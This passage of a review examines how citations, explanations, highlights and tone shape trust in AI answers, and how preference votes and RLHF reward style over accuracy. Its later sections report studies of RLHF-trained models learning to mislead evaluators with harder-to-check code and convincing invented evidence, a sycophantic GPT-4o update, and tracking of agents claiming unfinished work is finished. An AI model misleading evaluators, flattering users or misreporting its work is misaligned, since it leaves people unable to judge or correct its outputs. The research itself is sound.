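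Participants could spot some errors without clicking on anything. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put more than two thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. The contradictions were accidental and occurred on only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so the results don't show whether a contradiction would have reduced trust in a right answer just as much.

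### Citations that few people check

The links in that experiment led to good pages, which a real system can't guarantee. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, by Ding, Facciani and colleagues, tested how irrelevant citations affect trust. In March 2024, 303 people each put ten questions of their own to a system that ran on GPT-4 and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. One group saw no citations, and the others saw one or five, as small numbers after the answer. Hovering over a number showed the web address. The valid citations were the top Google results for the text of the answer. The random ones came from other participants' questions, so an answer about the distance to the Moon might cite a page on an unrelated topic.

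People trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust as much as five. Ding and colleagues report that random citations earned less trust than valid ones but more than none, probably because people rarely checked them. They hovered over a citation in only about 10% of answers (193 of 1,976). Checking seems to have removed the advantage of random citations, since trust averaged 7.55 when people checked one, which was not detectably different from the 7.73 for answers without citations.

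People who checked citations in the experiment trusted the answers less, but nobody was assigned to check. Checking may have lowered their trust, or people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check. Data from Kim and colleagues help a little to distinguish these explanations. When their participants had clicked on a link, they rated how well justified the answer was 0.25 points lower for right answers and 0.79 points lower for wrong ones. People clicked about equally often on both, so earlier doubts should have lowered both ratings by a similar amount. Some of the extra drop for wrong answers therefore probably came from what people read at the links.

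Ding and colleagues did not assess whether GPT-4's answers were right, or whether the valid citations supported them. Their experiment therefore shows that citations raise trust, but not that they help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. A system that attaches citations to both right and wrong answers will make both seem more trustworthy to the majority who don't check. In the real conversations that Biswas and Lin classified, users visibly checked or challenged an answer 28.7% of the time, but that figure includes actions other than opening a source.

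### Reading the evidence or an AI's account of it

If few people open links, a system could show them the relevant passages, or have a model read the passages and explain them. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared these options with 80 crowdworkers. Each judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to be as misleading as possible, and half were true. Some crowdworkers saw only the claim. Others also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a short GPT-3.5 explanation of why the claim was true or false, or both. A final group saw two explanations, one for why the claim was true and one for why it was false.

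GPT-3.5 wrote its explanations from the same ten passages, and 78% of them reached the right verdict. The researchers then compared people's accuracy on claims where the model was right with their accuracy on claims where it was wrong:

| What people saw | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was wrong | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 10 |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 33 |
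| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 29 |

(Anyone who judged a claim correctly when GPT-3.5 was wrong had reached the opposite verdict. The gap is therefore the sum of the two accuracy figures minus 100. With 16 people in each group, differences of a few points mean little.)

Overall, people were about equally accurate with the explanation (74%) and with the passages (73%), and they took one minute per claim with the explanation instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, people were less accurate than if they had seen only the claim. Many said that it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. Those who rejected a wrong explanation most often said they had noticed that it contradicted itself.

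Showing the passages alongside the explanation didn't solve the problem. People spent 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than with the passages alone, and did no better overall. Showing arguments for both sides reduced overreliance but also made people less accurate when the single explanation would have been right. For example, GPT-3.5 argued for and against the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. It made up a third-place ranking in the argument for the claim and gave his correct rank, fifth, in the argument against, and some readers believed the made-up ranking. Participants usually chose whichever side they found more convincing, so they were again judging accuracy partly by presentation.

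Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied a more routine kind of checking in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. Researchers and lawyers increasingly use AI to extract facts from long documents into a table, which someone then has to check. In the experiment, 162 people checked 15 entries about three articles on threatened species. On average, 30% of the entries were wrong. For example, one article reported that leaving carrion out for predators had cut attacks on the nests of a Scottish grouse from 53% to 22%. In the wrong version of the entry for this finding, the result was a 70% drop in predator sightings.

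One group had the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a standard search formula ranked as closest to the entry's wording. The last group read an explanation by GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. Irons and colleagues report each group's overall accuracy and the share of entries it accepted, which together determine how often the group accepted right and wrong entries. For example, people with explanations accepted 86.5% of entries and judged 80.8% correctly, so they must have accepted about 98% of the right entries and 60% of the wrong ones.

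| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right entries (derived) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Accepted wrong entries (derived) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Gap in points | 65 | 65 | 38 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Trust in the AI that filled in the table (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Seconds per entry | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |

The passages saved time and kept the gap as wide as the full article did. The explanations saved more time, but people who read them caught only about 40% of the errors, compared with 74% for the full article and 81% for the passages. Most of this loss does not show up in overall accuracy, because 70% of the entries were right and the explanations led people to accept nearly all of those. The three groups did not differ detectably in overall accuracy or confidence.

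The design probably made explanations look less helpful than they can be. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each entry and explain whether it was correct, but they had told that AI to justify the entry. It sometimes pointed out the error anyway. The result shows the danger of an explanation that argues for an answer while appearing to check it. An AI told to look for mistakes might have done much better. But chatbots often justify their own answers unprompted, so the problem also occurs outside the laboratory.

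Three passages may also be too few for some entries. A single paragraph can confirm where a study took place, but the evidence for a list of threats may be scattered across the article. When an entry was a list or a summary, people with the full article judged it more accurately than people with the explanation or the passages, though the difference between the full article and the passages could be due to chance.

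All three experiments fit the idea that an explanation is slightly better than no evidence and clearly worse than the evidence itself. The gap was 10 points when Si and colleagues gave people nothing, 22 when they gave an explanation and 33 when they gave passages. A resident who wants to check the invented permit deadline would be helped most by seeing the current sentence from the council's rules next to the answer. Si and colleagues suggest showing an explanation when it is likely to be right and the passages when it is likely to be wrong. To do this, a system would need a good estimate of its own accuracy, like the one Steyvers and colleagues used to match an answer's wording to the model's confidence.

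### Scores and highlights

Another approach is to mark the parts of an answer that are probably wrong. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) lists three ways to estimate which parts these are. The first uses the probabilities the model gave to its own words, since false statements tend to contain words with lower probabilities. The second is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers, which would have exposed DeepSeek-V3's guesses about Kalai's birthday. The third compares each statement with documents from a search, so an outdated council page could make the wrong 30-day deadline look correct.

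In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2024) showed 104 employees of a technology company an answer about Beyoncé's film roles. About half of the answer was wrong, and a correct Wikipedia paragraph appeared with it. Participants first rated the plain answer, then versions in which colours or numbers from 0 to 1 marked how factual each word or phrase was. Their trust in the system rose from 2.63 out of 7 for the plain version to between 3.21 and 3.62 for the marked ones, although the errors were the same.

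It can be reasonable to trust a system more when it points out its own mistakes. But the researchers had written the answer and all its scores by hand, so participants saw a detector that made no errors. Participants also rated only one answer, so the study can't show whether the marks helped them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. People who had thought the plain answer was accurate did lower their trust after seeing the marks, while the others raised theirs. This may be a sign of better calibration, but unusually high and low first ratings also tend to move towards the average when people rate something again.

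The same participants saw the answer linked to its source in two ways, by numbered references and by highlights in the Wikipedia paragraph. Both raised trust, to 3.40 with references and 3.23 with highlights. Both also lowered ratings of how easy the answer seemed to check, from 4.29 to 3.81, and some participants said the markings overwhelmed or distracted them.

Do and Geyer came closer to testing whether readers could tell correct statements from incorrect ones. They gave 148 IBM employees biographies written by ChatGPT in which, on average, 43% of the facts were wrong. After each biography, participants judged whether one statement was correct, and they could open the person's Wikipedia page to check. The markings were based on human reviewers' labels for every fact, so they were again as accurate as they could be.

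| How the biography treated doubtful facts | Trust (1 to 5) | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Left them unmarked | 3.22 | 78% |
| Highlighted them in orange | 3.23 | 66% |
| Highlighted the other facts in blue | 3.31 | 78% |
| Removed them | 3.87 | 86% |
| Made them vague | 3.87 | 90% |

Highlighting the doubtful facts brought no detectable benefit. With the highlights, people judged fewer statements correctly than with the plain text and opened Wikipedia less often (37% against 58%), but neither difference was statistically significant. If the drop in checking is real, readers may have treated the highlights as a substitute for looking things up.

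Removing doubtful facts or making them vague worked significantly better than highlighting them in orange. In the vague version, "moving to Paris in 1950" might become "moving to another country in the 1950s". Trust rose along with accuracy, and this time the higher trust was justified. But readers had not become better at spotting errors. The text no longer contained the errors, so nothing on the screen supported a false test statement. An automatic detector would also miss some errors and remove some true facts, and readers might trust the remaining errors more if they knew the system had filtered the text.

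### Warnings and tone

A more basic problem with general disclaimers is that they appear on right and wrong answers alike, so readers can't use them to decide which answers to doubt. They can help readers tell right answers from wrong ones only by getting them to check, and the disclaimers in Denecke and Gabarron's study had no consistent relation to whether people wanted a second opinion. The notices in Łajewska and Balog's second round did change people's choices, but those notices identified the weaker answer.

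Hedging can be more informative if the system hedges mainly when it is likely to be wrong. Do and Geyer cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and others in which participants answered medical questions and could consult other sources. Phrases like "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance and improved participants' judgments. However, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports that people who had the AI still did worse overall than people without it.

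Yazan and colleagues tested a friendly tone, which many chatbots have by default. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from GPT-4.1. Half of the answers were wrong. The warm chatbot's answers were the neutral ones rewritten to open with "Amazing question!", use emojis and close with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could search the web or ask other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

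People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. The friendly phrases gave them no additional evidence, so a more neutral tone can reduce overreliance without removing useful information. The size of the effect in everyday use is harder to judge, because participants found even the neutral chatbot fairly warm, rating it 4.78 out of 7 for warmth against 5.66 for the warm one. To screen out careless participants, the researchers also excluded anyone who had rushed through the survey agreeing with every answer, but this may have removed some of the people who rely on chatbots most.

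Access to the web did not eliminate overreliance. Whether participants checked an answer depended mainly on the person, including how much they already trusted chatbots, and less on the answer. Some participants checked every answer and others checked none. Only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited were ones the chatbot had linked to. A designer who adds links may therefore be helping people who would have checked anyway.

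Participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but those who visited ordinary websites were not. This doesn't mean that a second chatbot is generally a better check than a search engine, because Yazan and colleagues had chosen the most common misleading answers in search results as the chatbot's mistakes. A quick search was therefore likely to turn up the same error. For example, the chatbot named the Anopheles mosquito when asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, but the correct answer was the Champawat tigress. A hurried reader could easily find pages that seem to confirm the chatbot's answer, since mosquitoes as a group kill far more people than any tiger.

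### Comparing the aids

The table compares how often people accepted right and wrong answers with and without each aid. For the arguments on both sides, it instead shows how often people's verdicts matched the verdict in the single explanation.

| Aid | Right answers | Wrong answers | Effort for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links instead of a bare answer (Kim and colleagues) | 67% → 73% | 78% → 68% | About 20 seconds more per question |
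| Explanation instead of a bare answer (Kim and colleagues) | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% | Little extra time |
| Passages instead of the full article (Irons and colleagues) | 91% → 84% | 26% → 19% | 13 seconds less per entry |
| AI explanation instead of the full article (Irons and colleagues) | 91% → 98% | 26% → 60% | 20 seconds less per entry |
| Arguments for both sides instead of one explanation (Si and colleagues) | 87% → 73% | 65% → 44% | Must weigh two arguments |
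| Highlighted doubtful facts instead of plain text (Do and Geyer) | No detectable change | No detectable change | Must interpret the colours |

Only links moved both rates in the right direction. Every other aid with a detectable effect moved them up together or down together, so the best choice depends on how often the system is right and on what a mistake costs. If the system is right with probability p, and readers accept a share r of its right answers and w of its wrong ones, their own accuracy on questions with two possible answers is:

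accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

Theta was right half the time. Its users answered 52.6% of the questions correctly with links alone and 51.5% with links and an explanation. If people accepted answers at the same rates from a more accurate system, they would do better with both aids than with links alone once the system was right more than about 57% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, users would be right 74% of the time with both aids and 69% with links alone.

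However, they would also accept more wrong answers. In 100 questions, adding the explanation would lead them to accept about six more right answers and about one more wrong one. Links alone would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true of advice about chest pain, but probably not of a question about the population of Brazil. The exact threshold depends on the hard questions that Kim and colleagues chose, so an operator would need to measure how often its own users accept right and wrong answers to its own questions.

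## Using people's preferences to rank and train systems

An operator can count how often users accept right and wrong answers only if it knows which answers are right. Preferences are much easier to collect, because a person only has to say which of two answers they like better. Developers use large numbers of these judgments to compare and train systems, so the weight people give to presentation affects both how a system ranks and how it learns to write.

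### From votes to a ranking

The best-known collection of votes comes from Chatbot Arena, which began as a research project at UC Berkeley, later became LMArena and since January 2026 has been plain Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. To turn the votes into a ranking, Arena uses a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system a strength, β, and assumes that only the difference in strength matters:

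P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

Two equally strong systems each win half the time, and a system that is stronger by 1 wins 73% of the time. The difference in strength between two systems is the log-odds of winning, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes.

The same formula can describe single answers. Suppose that being correct adds 0.8 to the log-odds that a reader prefers an answer, and being polished adds 1.2 (both numbers are invented):

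| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | First answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and polished against wrong and plain | 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0 | 88% |
| Polished against plain, equally accurate | 1.2 | 77% |
| Correct against wrong, equally polished | 0.8 | 69% |
| Correct and plain against wrong and polished | 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 | 40% |

These readers care about accuracy, but they prefer a correct plain answer to a wrong polished one only 40% of the time. The 0.8 also combines how much readers care about accuracy with how often they can detect it.

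Now suppose one system gets 90% of its answers right but polishes 20% of them, while another gets 60% right and polishes 95%. If polish and accuracy are unrelated within each system, the less accurate system wins about 65% of the votes.

### From votes to training

RLHF puts the same kind of judgment to another use. Developers collect people's judgments of a model's answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It reads a question and an answer and produces a number, r. When the judgments are votes between pairs, training usually minimises

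loss = −log(1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_preferred − r_rejected)))

which is small when the preferred answer gets a much higher number than the rejected one. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with a score for each answer instead of each system. The developers then adjust the original model so that its answers get higher numbers. People don't read most of the answers written at this stage, so the model can gain from anything that the reward model associates with approval.

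A simpler way to optimise for a reward is to write several drafts and keep the one with the highest score, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with persuasive replies. Suppose that half of a model's drafts are right, half are polished, and the reward model has learned the weights 0.8 and 1.2 exactly. Keeping the best of four drafts would have these effects:

| | One draft | Best of four, if polish is unrelated to accuracy | Best of four, if polished drafts are usually wrong |
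|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 74% | 41% |
| Polished | 50% | 94% | 94% |

In the last column, only 20% of polished drafts are right, compared with 80% of plain ones. This could happen if polishing means adding specific figures that the model has to guess. Accuracy then falls, even though the score rewards correct answers. It doesn't have to fall, because with hundreds of drafts to choose from, the winner would almost always be both correct and polished. But this assumes that the reward model can recognise a correct answer, and it was trained on the preferences of people who may not have been able to recognise one themselves.

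### Errors that overall ratings miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined what a single overall rating captures. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from four models and human writers. Crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error, such as false statements, repetition or refusing a reasonable request. Other crowdworkers rated the texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the rating.

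Refusals lowered ratings the most. False statements had a much smaller effect, as did "inconsistency", which means misrepresenting information from the request. A system trained on such ratings could therefore lose less reward by guessing a deadline than by declining to give one.

The regression may understate how much people mind false statements, because it relied on crowdworkers to find them. When Hosking and colleagues checked a sample from a later experiment themselves, they found far more than the crowdworkers had. If many texts in the "no false statements" group actually contained some, the measured difference between the two groups would be too small. But even if people mind false statements more than the regression suggests, a reward model trained on their ratings would still learn little about errors they hadn't noticed.

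First impressions also affected the error reports. As an attention check, the researchers included answers that the same model had written to a different question. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more false statements in them, even though the mismatch didn't make the answers any less true. This looks like a reverse halo effect, in which one obvious flaw makes the rest of an answer seem worse.

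In the later experiment, hidden instructions told five models to write in a particular tone. The table shows how many of the resulting texts contained a false statement, leaving out those in which the model refused:

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers reported | Researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

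Crowdworkers, who had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, reported the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages fit samples of only about 50 to 60 texts per row (for example, 6 errors in 48 cautious texts and 14 in 57 assertive ones), so the assertive texts may not have been less accurate. The researchers were also testing their own hypothesis, so they weren't independent judges. Neither problem easily explains why crowdworkers reported fewer errors as the tone became more assertive. They might have done so because the assertive texts were more accurate, but the researchers' checks suggest the opposite.

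In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji planted flaws in machine-written answers. Their judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A false date is harder to notice than a short answer because the judge has to look it up.

Hosking and colleagues also suspected that RLHF makes models more assertive. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, and Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary, since the two models differed in many other ways. A better test would compare the same model before and after RLHF.

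### Training that makes errors harder to find

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such a comparison in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measuring accuracy instead of assertiveness. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. Then 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passages, but these averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), too long for most people to read closely in that time.

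In the programming task, a model wrote short programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one. They could run the program and write their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
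|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval after RLHF | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Mistaken judgments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at either task, but people approved of their answers more often. The last row shows the false positive rate, which rose by 24.1 percentage points in reading with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 in programming. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to the model getting different questions wrong. People didn't make less effort either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task in both cases and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF.

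Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes defended one answer at the start of an argument and the other at the end. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and people found its invented evidence more convincing. Readers in Kim's and Si's experiments used such contradictions to recognise bad explanations. RLHF made the contradictions rarer without making the model's answers more accurate.

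After RLHF, the programs were harder to read, with more complicated structures and fewer small, separate functions. The students had difficulty following the logic, so they relied on a few simple tests, and the wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, both models' programs were wrong. The one written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the one written before, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote. Optimising for approval can therefore make an answer less clear if that makes its faults harder to find.

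The programming experiment used no human feedback during training. The researchers had seen that students usually checked programs with a few easy tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. This reward matched students' judgments almost as well as students' judgments matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), but it was still only a model of human approval. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. Developers can reward correctness directly where a computer can check the result, as in much of mathematics and programming, but a computer can't check most advice about a rash.

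These figures shouldn't be applied to current chatbots. The models were small even in 2024, and the time limits were tight enough that people made many mistakes before RLHF. If a model can do a task well, giving correct answers may be the easiest way for it to get approval.

### Approval ratings in deployed systems

User approval can also mislead the developer of a large model, as happened at OpenAI in 2025. On 25 April, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people and agree with them too readily, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said it considers several things when choosing rewards, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main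 reward, which had been limiting flattery.

Trials with users had looked favourable before the release, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. Several changes went in together, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The incident also concerned flattery more than clarity, and a flattering answer can be long and badly organised. It is relevant here because rewarding correctness alongside approval did not prevent the problem, as the balance between the rewards also mattered.

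In the same month, Arena had to explain a high-profile entry on its leaderboard, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick submitted by Meta. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference". Arena promised to add the publicly available version, released more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changed its rules. Without this explanation, a developer choosing a model by its rank could have assumed that the public version would do as well.

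### Correcting for length

If a preference score partly rewards presentation, researchers can try to estimate that part and subtract it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) did this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares each system's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. A version of GPT-4 Turbo also picks the winners. The benchmark is quick and cheap to run, but it was easy to manipulate. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to answer "with as much detail as possible" raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, while telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

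The correction fits a regression with three terms:

log-odds of winning = system + length + instruction

The system term is the quality the benchmark is supposed to measure. The length term depends on how much longer one answer is than the other, and its effect levels off because the tenth extra sentence matters less than the first. The instruction term accounts for some tasks being harder for the baseline. The researchers then set the length term to zero to estimate how often the system would win if both answers were equally long.

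After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. A version of the open model Mistral that wrote much longer answers fell eight places as its win rate went from 34.9% to 30.0%. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

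Closer agreement with Arena's voters does not show a gain in accuracy. The voters also tend to prefer longer answers, so the result suggests only that the LLM judge had favoured length more than people do. The correction was also incomplete. After it, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 still won 33.8% of comparisons when told to be detailed and 21.6% when told to be concise. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that another model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested. Part of that variation may be fair, because a longer answer can contain something the user needs.

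*Style Outweighs Substance*, a 2025 conference paper, found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of what training had achieved. A win rate corrected for length can therefore be useful for predicting votes but still be a poor guide to whether the answers are true.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied a similar correction to human votes. LMSYS, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, added four features to the Bradley-Terry regression: the length of an answer and its numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. For each feature, it used the difference between the two answers relative to their total:

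(feature_A − feature_B) ÷ (feature_A + feature_B)

An answer of 520 tokens is hardly longer than one of 500 on this scale (a difference of 0.02), but 40 tokens is much longer than 20 (0.33). LMSYS then put the features on a common scale and estimated a coefficient for each:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
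| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

Length mattered most. An answer one unit higher on the length scale would beat an otherwise equal one about 56% of the time. The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression also included length, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists. Each feature's estimated effect therefore depends on which other features are in the regression.

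Several rankings changed considerably:

| Model | Rank before | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

GPT-4o mini's fall in the rankings supported earlier doubts that such a small model belonged near the top. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* looked at some of its contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and pointed to GPT-4o mini's distinctive lists and line breaks, and to Claude refusing slightly too many requests. Style control doesn't correct for refusals. Refusals had also influenced ratings more than any other factor in the data that Hosking and colleagues collected.

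In April 2025, Arena added emojis and emotional tone to its regression, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the tone of each chatbot's replies. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With the added features, Grok 3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. A friendly tone, which increased agreement with wrong answers in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, can therefore also be associated with a higher rank.

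Style control has since spread beyond Arena, for example to Scale AI's SEAL Showdown (*SEAL Showdown Technical Report*, 2025). In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reported two further biases in votes collected when the site turned an ordinary chat into a side-by-side comparison. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the earlier replies in the conversation had an advantage. Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the regression. Neither bias has anything to do with the quality of the answers, so correcting for it is uncontroversial.

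### Real clarity can disappear with the style

Removing the effect of a list is more debatable. The numbered steps in the invented parking answer help a resident renew a permit, even if the answer gets the deadline wrong. If two systems are equally accurate and one wins 60% of the votes because it sets out procedures in steps, style control may attribute the whole advantage to the lists and score the systems as equal. That result is useful for comparing accuracy, but it misleads a council that wants a system to explain its rules.

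For the two invented systems, the winner depends on how much of the polish helps readers. The less accurate, more polished system won about 65% of the votes. If polish is only decoration, the whole 1.2 should be removed, and the more accurate system wins with 56%. If half of the 1.2 comes from clarity that helps readers, only 0.6 should be removed, and the less accurate system still wins with 55%. The votes don't show which correction is right, because readers vote the same way whether a list helps them or merely impresses them.

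LMSYS also acknowledges that length and quality may be correlated for reasons the regression doesn't capture. An answer that works through a difficult question step by step may be both longer and more likely to be right, so subtracting the credit for length also subtracts some credit for the reasoning. The group hoped to run randomised trials to separate the effects of length and quality. Tone provides a clearer example, since very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena suggests is because some people ask a chatbot to "roast" them and therefore want a rude reply.

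Style control can also leave misleading features uncorrected. Changing the deadline in the parking answer from 14 days to 30 adds no length, headings, bold text or emojis. Style control would therefore treat the two versions as identical, and the system's score would still reflect readers' preferences, including any credit they gave to the false version.

### Votes for citations

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of regression to study how citations affect votes. It collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025 on answers from 13 models, nearly all of which could search the web. Users preferred longer answers (coefficient 0.334) and answers with more citations (0.209). They tended to favour answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and to vote against those that cited Wikipedia. The votes against Wikipedia may partly reflect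 questions about recent events, for which a general encyclopedia article is often a bad source.

To see whether the citations supported the text, Miroyan and colleagues used an LLM to split the answers from about 800 conversations into claims and compare each claim with the page it cited:

| Claims whose cited page... | Relation to votes |
|---|---|
| supported them | 0.285 |
| was irrelevant to them | 0.273 |
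| contradicted them | No significant effect |

Answers gained almost as much from claims with irrelevant citations as from claims with supporting ones. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between the two. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, random citations also raised trust, but by less than valid ones did. The results may differ because Ding's random citations came from unrelated questions, while the irrelevant pages in Miroyan's study were often close to the topic. Someone who glances at a link is more likely to notice a page about the wrong subject than a page that doesn't quite support the claim.

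The Search Arena result is a correlation. Answers that make more claims usually have more citations of both kinds, so the similar coefficients may partly reflect a preference for fuller answers. They don't show that adding an irrelevant link to an answer would win it votes. Ding's experiment is better evidence for that causal claim, although it measured trust rather than preference.

Votes did partly reflect the substance of answers. In a separate test on the general Chatbot Arena, Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search. Users had no significant preference overall, but on factual questions they preferred the version with search (p = 0.012). Citations can't explain this preference, because the researchers hid them. Users may have recognised better answers, or liked the precise figures, dates and names that a search tends to supply.

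Length also had a smaller effect for factual questions, where its coefficient was 0.156, less than half that for all questions together. A correction that uses one coefficient for every question will therefore subtract too much from long answers to factual questions and too little from long answers to some others. Someone choosing a system to answer questions about permit deadlines would do better with a ranking based only on questions of that kind.

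### Signals other than votes

Arena has begun to measure what happens after people receive an answer. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks AI agents, which carry out tasks, using signals such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or ask for another attempt. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures including unauthorised actions, false attribution and claims that unfinished work is finished. An agent can't hide an unauthorised action from this index by describing its work nicely, provided that whoever checks the session looks at what the agent did.

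Other signals still depend on users noticing mistakes. One measures how well a system responds to correction. It used to reward systems for fixing mistakes that users pointed out, so a system that made more mistakes had more chances to score. Since September 2026, it has also given credit for getting things right the first time. This is fairer, but if the score counts an uncorrected answer as correct, the system will get credit when a resident believes the wrong deadline and says thank you.

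Testers can avoid relying on users by building a known fault into the question. A test that Arena published in March 2026 gave over 80 models questions based on nonsensical premises. Individual models clearly objected to between 2% and 91% of the questions. A model that accepts a nonsensical premise can give a confident, detailed answer, but it gets no credit for doing so in this test.

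## Scoring usefulness and reliability separately

Even when testers can score accuracy without users, they still need users to find out whether answers are helpful. They should report the two results separately, because a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Helpful answers with poor citations

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) found that answers from four AI search engines seemed useful even though their citations often failed to support them. In February and March 2023, the researchers put 1,450 questions to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5 for fluency and for "perceived utility" (how helpful and informative it seemed) before comparing its sentences with the cited pages. The average ratings were 4.48 for fluency and 4.50 for perceived utility. Yet citations fully supported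 only 51.5% of the sentences (citation recall), and only 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision).

| | Bing Chat | NeevaAI | Perplexity | YouChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived utility (1 to 5) | 4.34 | 4.48 | 4.56 | 4.62 |
| Citation precision | 89.5% | 72.0% | 72.7% | 63.6% |
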